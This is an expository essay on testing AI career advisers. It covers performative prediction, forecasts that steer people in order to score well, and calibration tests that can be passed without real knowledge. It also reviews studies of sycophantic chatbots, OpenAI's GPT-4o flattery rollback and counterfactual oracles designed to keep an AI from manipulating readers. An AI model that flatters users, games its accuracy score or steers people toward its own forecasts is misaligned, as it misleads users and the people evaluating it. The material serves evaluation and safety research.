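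A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that result from using it:

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on D(θ).

The settings θ therefore affect the risk both by changing the forecasts and by changing the people who respond to them. As a result, a model can be called the best in two different senses.

A model is performatively stable if no alternative would have made smaller errors on the data that the model itself produced, so retraining it on those data would give the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each alternative judged on the data that it would have produced. Stability is fairly easy to check, since the data are at hand. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a recent survey (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), explains that optimality is much harder to certify, because it depends on how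 people would have responded to models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which works just as well as a story about jobs. Let X be 1 for people whose messages suggest that they enjoy change and −1 for people whose messages suggest the opposite, with equal numbers of each. The adviser announces a probability of ½ + θX that the person will endorse the new job. The true probability is

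½ + μX + εθX.

μ measures how much the two types really differ, and ε measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and the adviser gave everyone a forecast of 50%, then 70% of those who enjoy change would endorse the job. Each additional ten percentage points in the forecast would raise that share by 2.5 percentage points.

An analyst who ignored the forecast's effect would set θ = μ = 0.2. The stable setting is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267. The optimal setting, which minimizes squared error, is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The results for people with X = 1 are as follows.

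| Setting | θ | Announced | Actually endorse | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The model with the lowest error announces 90% and gets 80%. It beats the stable model, whose forecasts are exactly right. (The figures for people with X = −1 mirror these. The optimal model tells them 10%, and 20% endorse the job.)

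If the adviser announces p and a share q of people endorse the job, the average squared error is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term measures how unpredictable people are, and is largest when they divide evenly. The second measures how far the forecast is from the true rate. Exaggerating by ten points adds 0.010 to the optimal model's second term, but it also moves endorsement from 76.7% to 80%, further from an even split, which reduces the first term by 0.019.

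Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low error, which they call "learning" and "steering". Learning means fitting people as they are, and steering means moving them to where they are easier to predict. If a forecast of 90% had been scored on the outcomes that followed the stable model's forecasts, its error would have been 0.197, the highest so far. It achieves the lowest error only because people hear it and their outcomes shift towards it.

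The incentive to exaggerate is even stronger in the example where a forecast of p leads a share 0.30 + 0.60p of people to endorse the move. The average squared error is then 0.30 − 0.20p², which falls as p rises. The honest forecast of 75% has an error of 0.1875. If the adviser told everyone they were certain to endorse the move, 90% would do so, and the error would be only 0.10. A company that rewarded its adviser for accuracy would therefore encourage it to exaggerate.

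Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecast can affect the outcome, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast short of complete certainty is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but these rules make the stakes far higher at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee the same closeness.

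A simpler remedy is to train the adviser on outcomes that have already happened and treat them as fixed, so that it gains nothing by steering the person. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts. That would remove the exaggeration, but the 75% forecast was also self-consistent and required no knowledge of anyone.

### Passing every calibration test

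A tester who noticed the exaggeration might insist on calibration, which would rule out those 90% forecasts because only 80% of them come true. She could also check calibration within groups, which would expose the adviser that told restless and settled people the same thing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how far even checks within groups can fall short.

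In his set-up, a calibration test is a weight, c(x,p), that depends on a person's characteristics x and on the forecast p. Let y be 1 if she endorses the option and 0 if she doesn't. The forecaster passes the test if the average of

c(x,p) × (y − p)

is close to zero. If c is 1 for everybody, the test checks only that the average forecast matches the overall rate. If c is 1 for nurses over fifty and 0 for everyone else, it checks whether forecasts for those nurses run too high or too low. Statisticians call a forecaster that passes a whole collection of such tests multicalibrated.

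Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find such forecasts efficiently, however people respond to them. The response may even jump, which the 1954 proofs did not allow. One method that he describes goes like this:

1. Before each forecast, the algorithm looks back at its past errors and gives more weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts.
2. It searches for a probability at which the weighted errors cancel out. If there isn't one, it announces 0% or 100%, whichever leans against the past errors.
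3. It announces the forecast, records what happens, and moves on to the next person.
4. Once it has finished learning, it keeps all the forecasting rules that it used along the way and picks one at random for each new person.

The balancing in the second step keeps each new error from adding to an existing imbalance in one direction. The total error on any test therefore grows only with the square root of the number of people, so the average error shrinks towards zero. With 100 tests and a million people, Perdomo's formula gives 95% confidence that no test will show an average error above about 0.02. With 10,000 people, the guarantee weakens to 0.21, though this is a worst case and real errors may be smaller.

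During the learning stage, the guarantee would hold even if an opponent saw each forecast and then chose the outcome to make it wrong. So the algorithm needs no theory of what people want. It learns which groups endorse more often after hearing its forecasts, and those differences may be real. But the procedure does not separate what people would have thought anyway from what the forecasts made them think.

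Perdomo then shows that forecasts which pass a suitable set of these tests are performatively stable. They need not be anywhere near optimal, and he proves it with an example in which everyone is alike, so there are no characteristics to use. The response is

- p + 0.01 if the announced p is 50% or less
- p − 0.01 if it is above 50%.

No single forecast is self-consistent, because the line jumps over the diagonal at 50%. Suppose the adviser tells a randomly chosen half of the people exactly 50% and the other half slightly more, say 50.001%. About 51% of the first half and 49% of the second endorse the option, so the errors cancel. The adviser passes any test whose weight changes smoothly with the forecast, because such a test gives the two halves almost the same weight. Only a test that separated the two forecasts would detect the errors, which are one percentage point each.

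The adviser tells everyone roughly 50%, and half of them endorse the option, so the forecasts are useless for telling who will endorse it. The average squared error is 0.25, which equals the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of the variation. This is also about the largest error any forecast could produce in this example. If the adviser had told everyone 0%, only 1% would have endorsed the option, and if it had told everyone 100%, 99% would have. The error in either case would have been 0.01.

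Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts are not enough, and that a good predictor in such settings has to steer people. A tester should be wary of that standard. In his example, all the people are alike, so there is nothing to know about any individual. The forecaster with an error of 0.25 knows as much about them as the forecaster with an error of 0.01. The second has a lower error only because it talked people into agreement, and it would have done equally well by talking them all out of the option.

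The jump at 50% is artificial, but jumps do occur in practice. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off. An adviser that showed a green tick above 50% and a red cross below it might also produce a jump.

### What this does to the comparison with self-knowledge

One way to test the superior-knowledge claim is to collect a forecast from the person and one from the adviser, then see which is closer to the outcome. This comparison favours the adviser if the person has heard the adviser's forecast and has not acted on her own forecast.

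In the example of the restless and settled people, suppose that hearing no forecast has the same effect as hearing 50%. Without a forecast, 66% of the restless and 54% of the settled would endorse the move. Suppose also that each person knows the figure for their own group and privately writes it down. The adviser can't tell the two groups apart and announces 75% to everyone.

After the announcement, 81% of the restless and 69% of the settled endorse the move. People's own forecasts are 15 points too low in both groups, while the adviser's are off by 6 points. The average squared error is 0.206 for people's own forecasts and 0.188 for the adviser's. By that score, the adviser knows people better than they know themselves, even though they knew exactly what they would have done without the announcement and the adviser couldn't tell one person from another.

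If the adviser had sealed its forecast, the result would have reversed, with errors of 0.236 for the people and 0.263 for the adviser. Both errors would have been higher than before because endorsement without the forecast is closer to an even split.

A weaker response to the forecast would also make people's own forecasts more accurate than the adviser's. If the rates for people left alone stay the same, but each extra ten points on the forecast adds only one point to endorsement, roughly as it did at OkCupid, the forecast that is right on average is about 61%. After hearing it, 67% of the restless and 55% of the settled endorse the move, so people's own forecasts miss by about one point and the adviser's by six.

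How much of the adviser's apparent advantage is real therefore depends on the slope of the response, which its record doesn't show. If everyone hears a forecast of 75% and 75% endorse the move, the probability of endorsement might be 0.30 + 0.60p, where p is the forecast, or it might be 75% whatever people hear. Any number of other lines would also fit, because the record gives only one point. Records with varied forecasts don't solve the problem by themselves, because an adviser usually gives higher forecasts to people who were already more likely to be pleased. A tester would have to vary the forecast at random to find the slope.

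### Where the theory fits advice badly

All of these results concern averages over many people. An adviser's calibration across a million users doesn't show whether its 80% forecast was right for the woman with the job offer, or whether the forecast helped cause the outcome it predicted.

Perdomo's 2025 theorems also assume that a person's outcome depends only on her own characteristics and her own forecast. Career advice can violate that assumption. If an adviser tells forty people that they would thrive in the same vacant post, thirty-nine will be disappointed for reasons that have little to do with their tastes.

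Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory also treats the environment as reacting to each model as if it were the first one deployed, though researchers have since developed versions that drop this assumption. Real users hear about an adviser's past successes. If a company advertises a record of accurate forecasts, people may believe the next forecast more readily, which would change how they respond. Palacio-Vera notes that, in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the correct public forecast depends on how much people believe it, so an adviser may have to keep revising its numbers as its reputation grows.

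Perdomo assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not the characteristics the forecaster relies on. In his example of heart disease, a patient's age and smoking history are already settled when the doctor makes the forecast. The 2020 framework allows forecasts to change both. An AI adviser relies on what a person has told it, and she may have first heard some of that from the adviser, such as that she puts advancement first. If a tester then checks calibration separately for ambitious people, the tester will be sorting people partly by what the adviser told them about themselves.

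## Measuring endorsement without measuring flattery

The calculations above treated each person's endorsement as a known 1 or 0. In practice, a tester has to ask people what they endorse, and people who like an adviser may answer more favorably about anything connected with it. AI advisers tend to be likeable, partly because companies train them on users' ratings.

### How agreement changes ratings and verdicts

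Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models side with the user. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which the writer described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong, and the forum decided that they were. The models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. They also affirmed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

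The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the forum had ruled against in one of four quarrels, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

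| Outcome | First imagined quarrel study | Second imagined quarrel study | Live chat about own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

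In their messages to the other person in the conflict, people also apologised or admitted fault more often after a non-sycophantic answer (75% of messages) than after a sycophantic one (50%).

In the live chats, sycophancy moved people's verdict on their own conduct (first row) more than twice as far as it moved their rating of the answer. That verdict closely resembles endorsement, since both are judgements that one did the right thing. Flattery could therefore affect the woman's answer even if a tester asked only about her new job and never mentioned the adviser. It may have raised V(B,B), her real verdict on the job, and also made her answer more generous than that verdict.

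Disliking or distrusting the adviser may not protect her from its flattery. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply lower on quality and trust when told an AI had written it, but sycophancy changed their view of the quarrel by about the same amount in both groups.

The experiments compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so part of each effect may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Harm is also less clear in the live chats than in the imagined quarrels. The forum had judged the imagined quarrels, but the researchers heard only one side of the real ones, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

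### What a thumbs-up records

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a Claude model to look for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. For instance, Claude might confirm a user's guess about what her partner is secretly thinking, declare the partner toxic, or write a break-up message that she sends word for word.

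Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general, whether the potential harm involved false beliefs, value judgements or actions. A smaller number of conversations contained signs of actual harm. In these, approval was well below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret, but still above it when they had adopted false beliefs.

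One explanation is that people give a conversation a lower rating when they notice that it harmed them. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone with a new false belief thinks she has learned something. But the method also accounts for part of the difference in ratings. The researchers identified regretted actions from remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", and false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". People who write such remarks will probably rate the conversation accordingly.

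The data have other limits. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to create false beliefs. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, so testers should trust positive ratings least when the advice is personal.

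False beliefs can distort endorsement as well as approval. Suppose the adviser wrongly convinced the woman that her old manager had been blocking her promotion. She would honestly say she was glad she left, but her answer would depend on a false belief.

### Why feeling known is weak evidence

People may also approve of an adviser because it seems to understand them. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handing each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their thirteen statements came from a newsstand astrology book. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the sketch about 4.3 on average, and all but one gave the test a 4 or a 5.

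One of the statements was that the student sometimes had serious doubts about having made the right decision. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted it and one was unsure. An AI adviser could tell the woman the same thing about her career, and she might find it perceptive, even though it would be true of almost anyone facing such a choice.

Forer's results show that a high rating can be very weak evidence of insight. His test offered no real insight into the 39 students who took it, yet 38 of them rated it 4 or 5. Suppose everyone would give one of those ratings to an adviser with real insight into them. If Forer's students were typical, a rating of 4 or 5 would then multiply the odds that an adviser had real insight by only 39/38, or about 1.03.

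The students' ratings of the sketch rose with the number of statements they accepted, but their ratings of the test did not. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of individual statements. Three weeks after revealing the trick, he asked the students what scores they had given. Of the sixteen students present who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered giving a lower score.

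Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, ran a modern version with 238 people who played a simulated investment game. Participants received invented predictions about their investing, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from a personality assessment. The researchers randomly assigned each person favourable or unfavourable predictions. They estimated that a favourable AI prediction scored about 5.1 on a seven-point scale of validity. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever their source.

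The pleasantness of a prediction therefore mattered almost twice as much as whether it came from an AI or astrology. No prediction used real information about the participant, so accuracy can't explain the gap. People might be harder to fool about their own careers than about a game they have just played, because they have more to check a prediction against.

Friendliness can also make an adviser seem better informed than it is. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared warm versions of a chatbot with cold ones. Some participants used a chatbot that had no access to their earlier conversations, yet they still rated the warm versions about 13 points higher for personalisation on a 100-point scale.

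### What happens when approval trains the adviser

Companies use ratings to train models as well as to judge them, which can teach a model to seek approval rather than be useful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

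Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. The comparison may have been sound, but it only measured whether people liked the model.

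OpenAI also noted that a model's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. A year of someone's messages could help an adviser understand her, but could also show it which compliments she likes.

Ratings don't always push a model this far. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers checked whether the answers that the preference model scored highest were disempowering. Selecting by its scores didn't much change the share of disempowering answers, so on these prompts the preference model neither strongly favoured such answers, as users seemed to, nor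 strongly selected against them. The prompts were not typical of ordinary use, and the model that labelled the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether the timing of feedback matters. They trained two versions of a small language model as shopping assistants. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. Another language model gave the ratings.

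The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had to ask the assistant which products met a given requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. They rated the service before and after learning whether anything they had bought met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
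|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The last row scores each decision −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that met it. People who used the first assistant would on average have done better to buy nothing, yet they rated it as highly as the other group rated theirs. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions, while the other group's clearly did. The same question can therefore be informative about one adviser and useless about another, and a tester can't tell which without knowing how the company trained its adviser.

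Hindsight is unusually reliable in shopping because questions such as whether a television has 8K resolution have definite answers, and the participants learned those answers from the researchers rather than the assistant. The researchers also told them what to want, so the assistant had no chance to change their preferences. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but an adviser could still raise it by changing what people want, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories.

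### A chatbot that people liked and that helped

High ratings don't show that an adviser is flattering people, either. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to either a chatbot session of about 20 minutes or a control group that only filled in surveys. The chatbot looked for a painful belief, such as "I'll never find love again", asked about the evidence for and against it, and suggested other ways to see what had happened.

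Among people who completed the follow-up a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The chatbot group also rated trust and empathy higher, and rated their willingness to recommend the app at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 in the control group.

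So a chatbot can challenge people, earn their approval and leave them feeling better. The trial can't show that the challenges caused the improvement, because the control group had no conversation, and a sympathetic chat without any challenge might have helped as much. The chatbot group also saw a "recovery score", which could have influenced their later answers, and about a third of participants did not complete the one-week survey. The results are group averages, so they don't show that the people who liked the chatbot most recovered most.

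Lower distress doesn't prove that people saw their situation more accurately. One participant came away believing that they had done their best and been "failed by someone I trusted", which may well be true but is also what a flatterer would have told them.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues was less encouraging. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Conversations with the warm versions also improved people's mood by an average of 2.5 points more, but this effect shrank over the month. At the end, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, but people who had used them were keener to seek AI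 companionship in future.

A wish to return is therefore a poor sign of benefit, and first impressions can overstate even how much people will keep liking an adviser. But people rated warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout, which suggests that they can separate pleasantness from usefulness when asked to. They may find it harder to discount agreement, since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers also raised ratings of quality.

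### How to ask

A tester can start by asking separate questions about the option, the advice and the adviser.

| Subject | Example question |
|---|---|
| Option | "Knowing what you know now, would you take the new job again?" |
| Advice | "The adviser said you would have more say over your work. Do you?" |
| Adviser | "Did you enjoy using it, and would you use it again?" |

The tester should ask her about the job before anyone mentions the adviser, so that her feelings about the adviser are less likely to colour her answer. Following Forer, the tester should go through the adviser's statements one at a time instead of asking whether the advice was good overall. The tester can check some of these statements, such as a forecast of promotion within six months, against records.

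Asking the woman about the job and the adviser separately makes her less likely to praise the job when she means to praise the adviser. It doesn't undo any effect that flattery has had on her opinion of the job. If the adviser convinced her that only a brave person would have moved, she may sincerely have a higher opinion of her decision to move.

The interviewer should have no connection with the adviser or the company behind it, and should not know what the adviser recommended. A user may hesitate to criticise the adviser when talking to it, especially if she expects to use it again. An outside interviewer can also reach people who have stopped using the adviser. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation, so they regard their count of harmful cases as a lower bound.

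People who don't answer the survey can change the result a good deal. Suppose two-thirds of those who took the new job answer, and 80% of them endorse the move. If only half of the rest would have endorsed it, the figure for the whole group is 70%. The interviewer should try hard to reach everyone, and the tester should report how many never replied. People may still want to look sensible to an independent interviewer, so someone who left a secure job may not want to admit that it was a mistake.

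The interview should also wait until the main consequences are known. For a job, that might be after she has finished her probation, had her first review and learned whether the promised responsibilities exist. The two to three weeks allowed in the UK trial of personal advice would be too short. Waiting gives early excitement time to fade and lets her discover any false claims about the new firm, much as the shoppers discovered what they had bought.

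Waiting won't remove the extra liking that comes from having chosen the job, or correct a false belief that nothing in her daily life contradicts. Waiting also gives people time to feel better on their own. In the breakup trial, the control group's distress had fallen about three-quarters as far as the chatbot group's after a month. If the chatbot's makers had reported only their own users' improvement, they would have credited the chatbot with a recovery that would mostly have happened anyway. The tester should also record whether she kept talking to the adviser while she waited. If it spent six months explaining away every bad week, her answers in the final interview would reflect those conversations as well as the original advice.

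The tester can also build a blunt version of the adviser that gives the same recommendation, reasons and forecast as the usual version, but without compliments or reassurance. The tester randomly assigns each person to one version. Suppose 85% of people approve of the usual version and 80% later endorse what they did, compared with 60% and 74% for the blunt version. Tone then raises approval by 25 points and endorsement by 6. The comparison has to include everyone who used each version, even those who didn't follow the advice, because people may be less willing to follow blunt advice.

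The wording needs care, since a blunt adviser could easily sound disapproving. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite problem with neutral replies, which people often took as approval. The tester should first try the wording on other people and ask them whether the adviser seems for or against the move.

Changing an adviser's tone doesn't remove flattery from the content of its advice. If the woman was already leaning towards the new job and the adviser recommended it to please her, a blunter version of the adviser will recommend it too. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately. Agreement changed how people judged the quarrel, but whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference.

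A plain tone may even hide this kind of flattery. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan Sun and Ting Wang had people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. People grew suspicious when the chatbot changed its position to match theirs and complimented them, but often found it more authentic when it changed its position in a neutral tone.

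To look for flattery in the content, the tester can describe the same two jobs to the adviser twice, once as someone leaning towards staying and once as someone leaning towards leaving. If the adviser's account of how secure the new firm is or how often it promotes people changes, it is telling the person what she wants to hear, because her leaning is no evidence of those facts. A change in the recommendation alone wouldn't prove flattery, since her leaning is some evidence of what would suit her.

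## Testing sealed forecasts on people who get no advice

Careful interviewing can keep a woman's opinion of the adviser out of her answer about the job, but it can't undo the effect of the adviser's forecast on her opinion of the job. To avoid that effect, the tester has to keep the forecast from her, so that it can't raise her hopes, make her work harder or give her a number to repeat.

### How to run the test

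Suppose 2,000 people have each received a job offer and haven't yet decided whether to stay (option A) or move (option B).

1. Everyone describes their situation by answering the same written questions. The adviser reads the answers, and any old messages that people agree to share, but doesn't reply.
2. Each person records two forecasts: her chance of endorsing A in six months if she stays, and of endorsing B if she moves.
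3. The adviser records its own forecasts for both options without seeing hers. The tester stores them where nobody can read or change them.
4. A random draw puts half of the people in the no-advice arm, where they hear nothing from the adviser. The other half get its advice in the usual way.
5. Everyone makes their own choice.
6. Six months later, an interviewer who knows neither the forecasts nor who got advice asks each person whether the option she took was right for her.
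7. The tester opens the forecasts for that option and works out the squared error of hers and the adviser's.

The first step uses written questions because a chat can amount to advice. An adviser that asked what was stopping her from leaving would have hinted that she should leave.

The main comparison uses only the no-advice arm. Suppose the average squared error there is 0.20 for people's own forecasts and 0.18 for the adviser's. If the two forecasts for the same person typically differ by 20 percentage points, the tester would need about 630 people for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. An arm of 1,000 leaves some room for dropouts.

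The advised arm is also useful as a comparison. Suppose the adviser's forecasts for the options people took average 80% in both arms, and 80% of the advised people endorse their choice, compared with 68% of the others. The forecasts would match the endorsement rate among advised people but be 12 points too high for people who got no advice. Some of that gap might arise because the advice led people to better options, so it doesn't measure only how much the advice changed their judgement.

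If the adviser's forecasts beat people's own in the no-advice arm, it knew something about how people judge their choices when it hasn't influenced them, which its record with users could never have shown. But the result wouldn't show that its advice is good. A person's judgment of a choice can differ from what is good for her, and an adviser that knows her well might still harm her by telling her what it knows. For instance, a gloomy but accurate forecast might stop her from trying.

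The adviser could even forecast better than people do without knowing anything about them as individuals. Suppose everyone is 95% sure they will endorse the option they take, and 70% of them do. Their average squared error is 0.27, while an adviser that forecast 70% for everyone would have an error of 0.21. The tester should therefore check whether the adviser also beats a forecast that gives everyone the same probability.

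### Why the company's records are not enough

If the forecast is a fixed function of what the adviser knows about each person, a company generally can't use records of advised users, even millions of them, to calculate what would have happened without advice. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*.

Some made-up numbers show why. Let x be the chance of endorsing the new job that the adviser calculates from what someone has written, and suppose it always announces exactly that figure. Let y be the share of such people who go on to endorse the job. One possibility is that

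y = x,

so the adviser has read everyone correctly and the announcement makes no difference. Another is that

y = 0.4x + 0.6f,

where f is the forecast people hear. The announcement now does more than half of the work. But f always equals x, so the second formula also gives y = 0.4x + 0.6x = x. The company would have exactly the same records in either case.

| Adviser's figure for the person (x) | Endorse after hearing that figure, under either formula | Endorse after hearing 50%, if y = x | Endorse after hearing 50%, if y = 0.4x + 0.6f |
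|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 34% |

The two formulas come apart only when some people hear a figure other than x, as in the last two columns.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three conditions under which records can separate the effect of the forecast from that of the person's own characteristics. The most dependable is randomness in the forecast. Suppose x is 70% for a group of people, and the adviser tells a random half of them 60% and the rest 80%. If y = x, both halves endorse the job at the same rate. Under the other formula, 64% of the first half and 76% of the second endorse it. About 230 people in each half would usually be enough to detect that difference. If the forecast's weight were only about 0.1, as the OkCupid results suggest, the difference would be 2 points and the tester would need about 8,400 people in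 each half.

Records can also be enough when the forecasting rule is more complicated than the direct link between people's characteristics and their verdicts. Suppose the adviser's forecast is the square of some score, and an analyst knows that the score's direct effect on endorsement is linear. Any curve in the results must then come from the forecast. A language model's forecasts depend on people's messages in complicated ways, but this method is still hard to rely on because the direct link between people's circumstances and their later happiness may be just as complicated.

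The remaining condition applies when the adviser shows only a few results, such as a green tick above 50% and a red cross below it. People at 49% and 51% are nearly alike, so a jump in endorsement between them must come from the tick. This comparison measures the tick's effect on people near the cut-off, but gives little evidence about anyone else unless the tick affects everybody equally.

All three methods require the company to have recorded the forecasts people saw. They also assume that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome. In simulations based on census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could recover the forecasts' effect from 200,000 records even when the forecasts contained only a little random noise. With fewer records, their estimates became less reliable for forecasts far from the ones people had received.

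To learn how a woman would judge the job if nobody had advised her, the tester needs to pick some people at random to hear no forecast. Varying the figure between 65% and 75% isn't enough, because hearing no forecast is a bigger change than hearing a slightly different one.

### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

Sealed forecasts can be used to train an adviser as well as to test it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this for oracles, by which they mean AIs that can only answer questions. They worried that a very capable oracle might word its answers to manipulate its readers into giving it more power.

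In their design, which they call a counterfactual oracle, chance decides whether anyone will read an answer. Most of the time people read it, and the oracle gets no reward, however accurate it was. Occasionally the system erases the answer before anyone sees it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 if it didn't, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody does.

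*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to show that testing sealed forecasts on people who get no advice removes the forecaster's incentive to steer people. A forecaster whose predictions are seen might gain by predicting that a share will be worthless within a week, if enough people believe it and their reaction makes the company collapse.

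Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast was erased before anyone read it, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the forecast was published, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6, and whose published forecast was 6, made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not.

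A network trained on published forecasts could have settled on 10.5 for the same company, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Readers would have judged that forecast perfect and the counterfactual network's forecast wrong, even though the counterfactual network was right about the company left alone and the other was off by 4.5. A firm that compared two career advisers only by their records with users could likewise drop the one that knew people better.

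*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a version of the oracle that answers as if its users were looking at a blank screen. Rewarding this oracle does not require erasures, but it still has to learn how people behave when they see nothing useful. It could learn this from random erasures or, as Holtman suggests, from occasions when people got an answer to some unrelated question. For a career adviser, these might be users who asked only for recipes, though they may differ from people who wanted career advice.

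### Patients who get no risk score

Medicine has a similar problem with risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score showing that a drug makes emergency hospital admission more likely. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, so fewer patients are admitted. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is. Doctors who trust the new score may start prescribing the drug again.

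Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Analysts can use these patients to update the score, because it has not affected their treatment. If the group is chosen at random, it also works like the control group of a clinical trial.

Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a hold-out set, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Similarly, people who ignored the adviser's recommendation can't serve as a no-advice arm. They heard the recommendation and may have rejected it because they knew something the adviser didn't.

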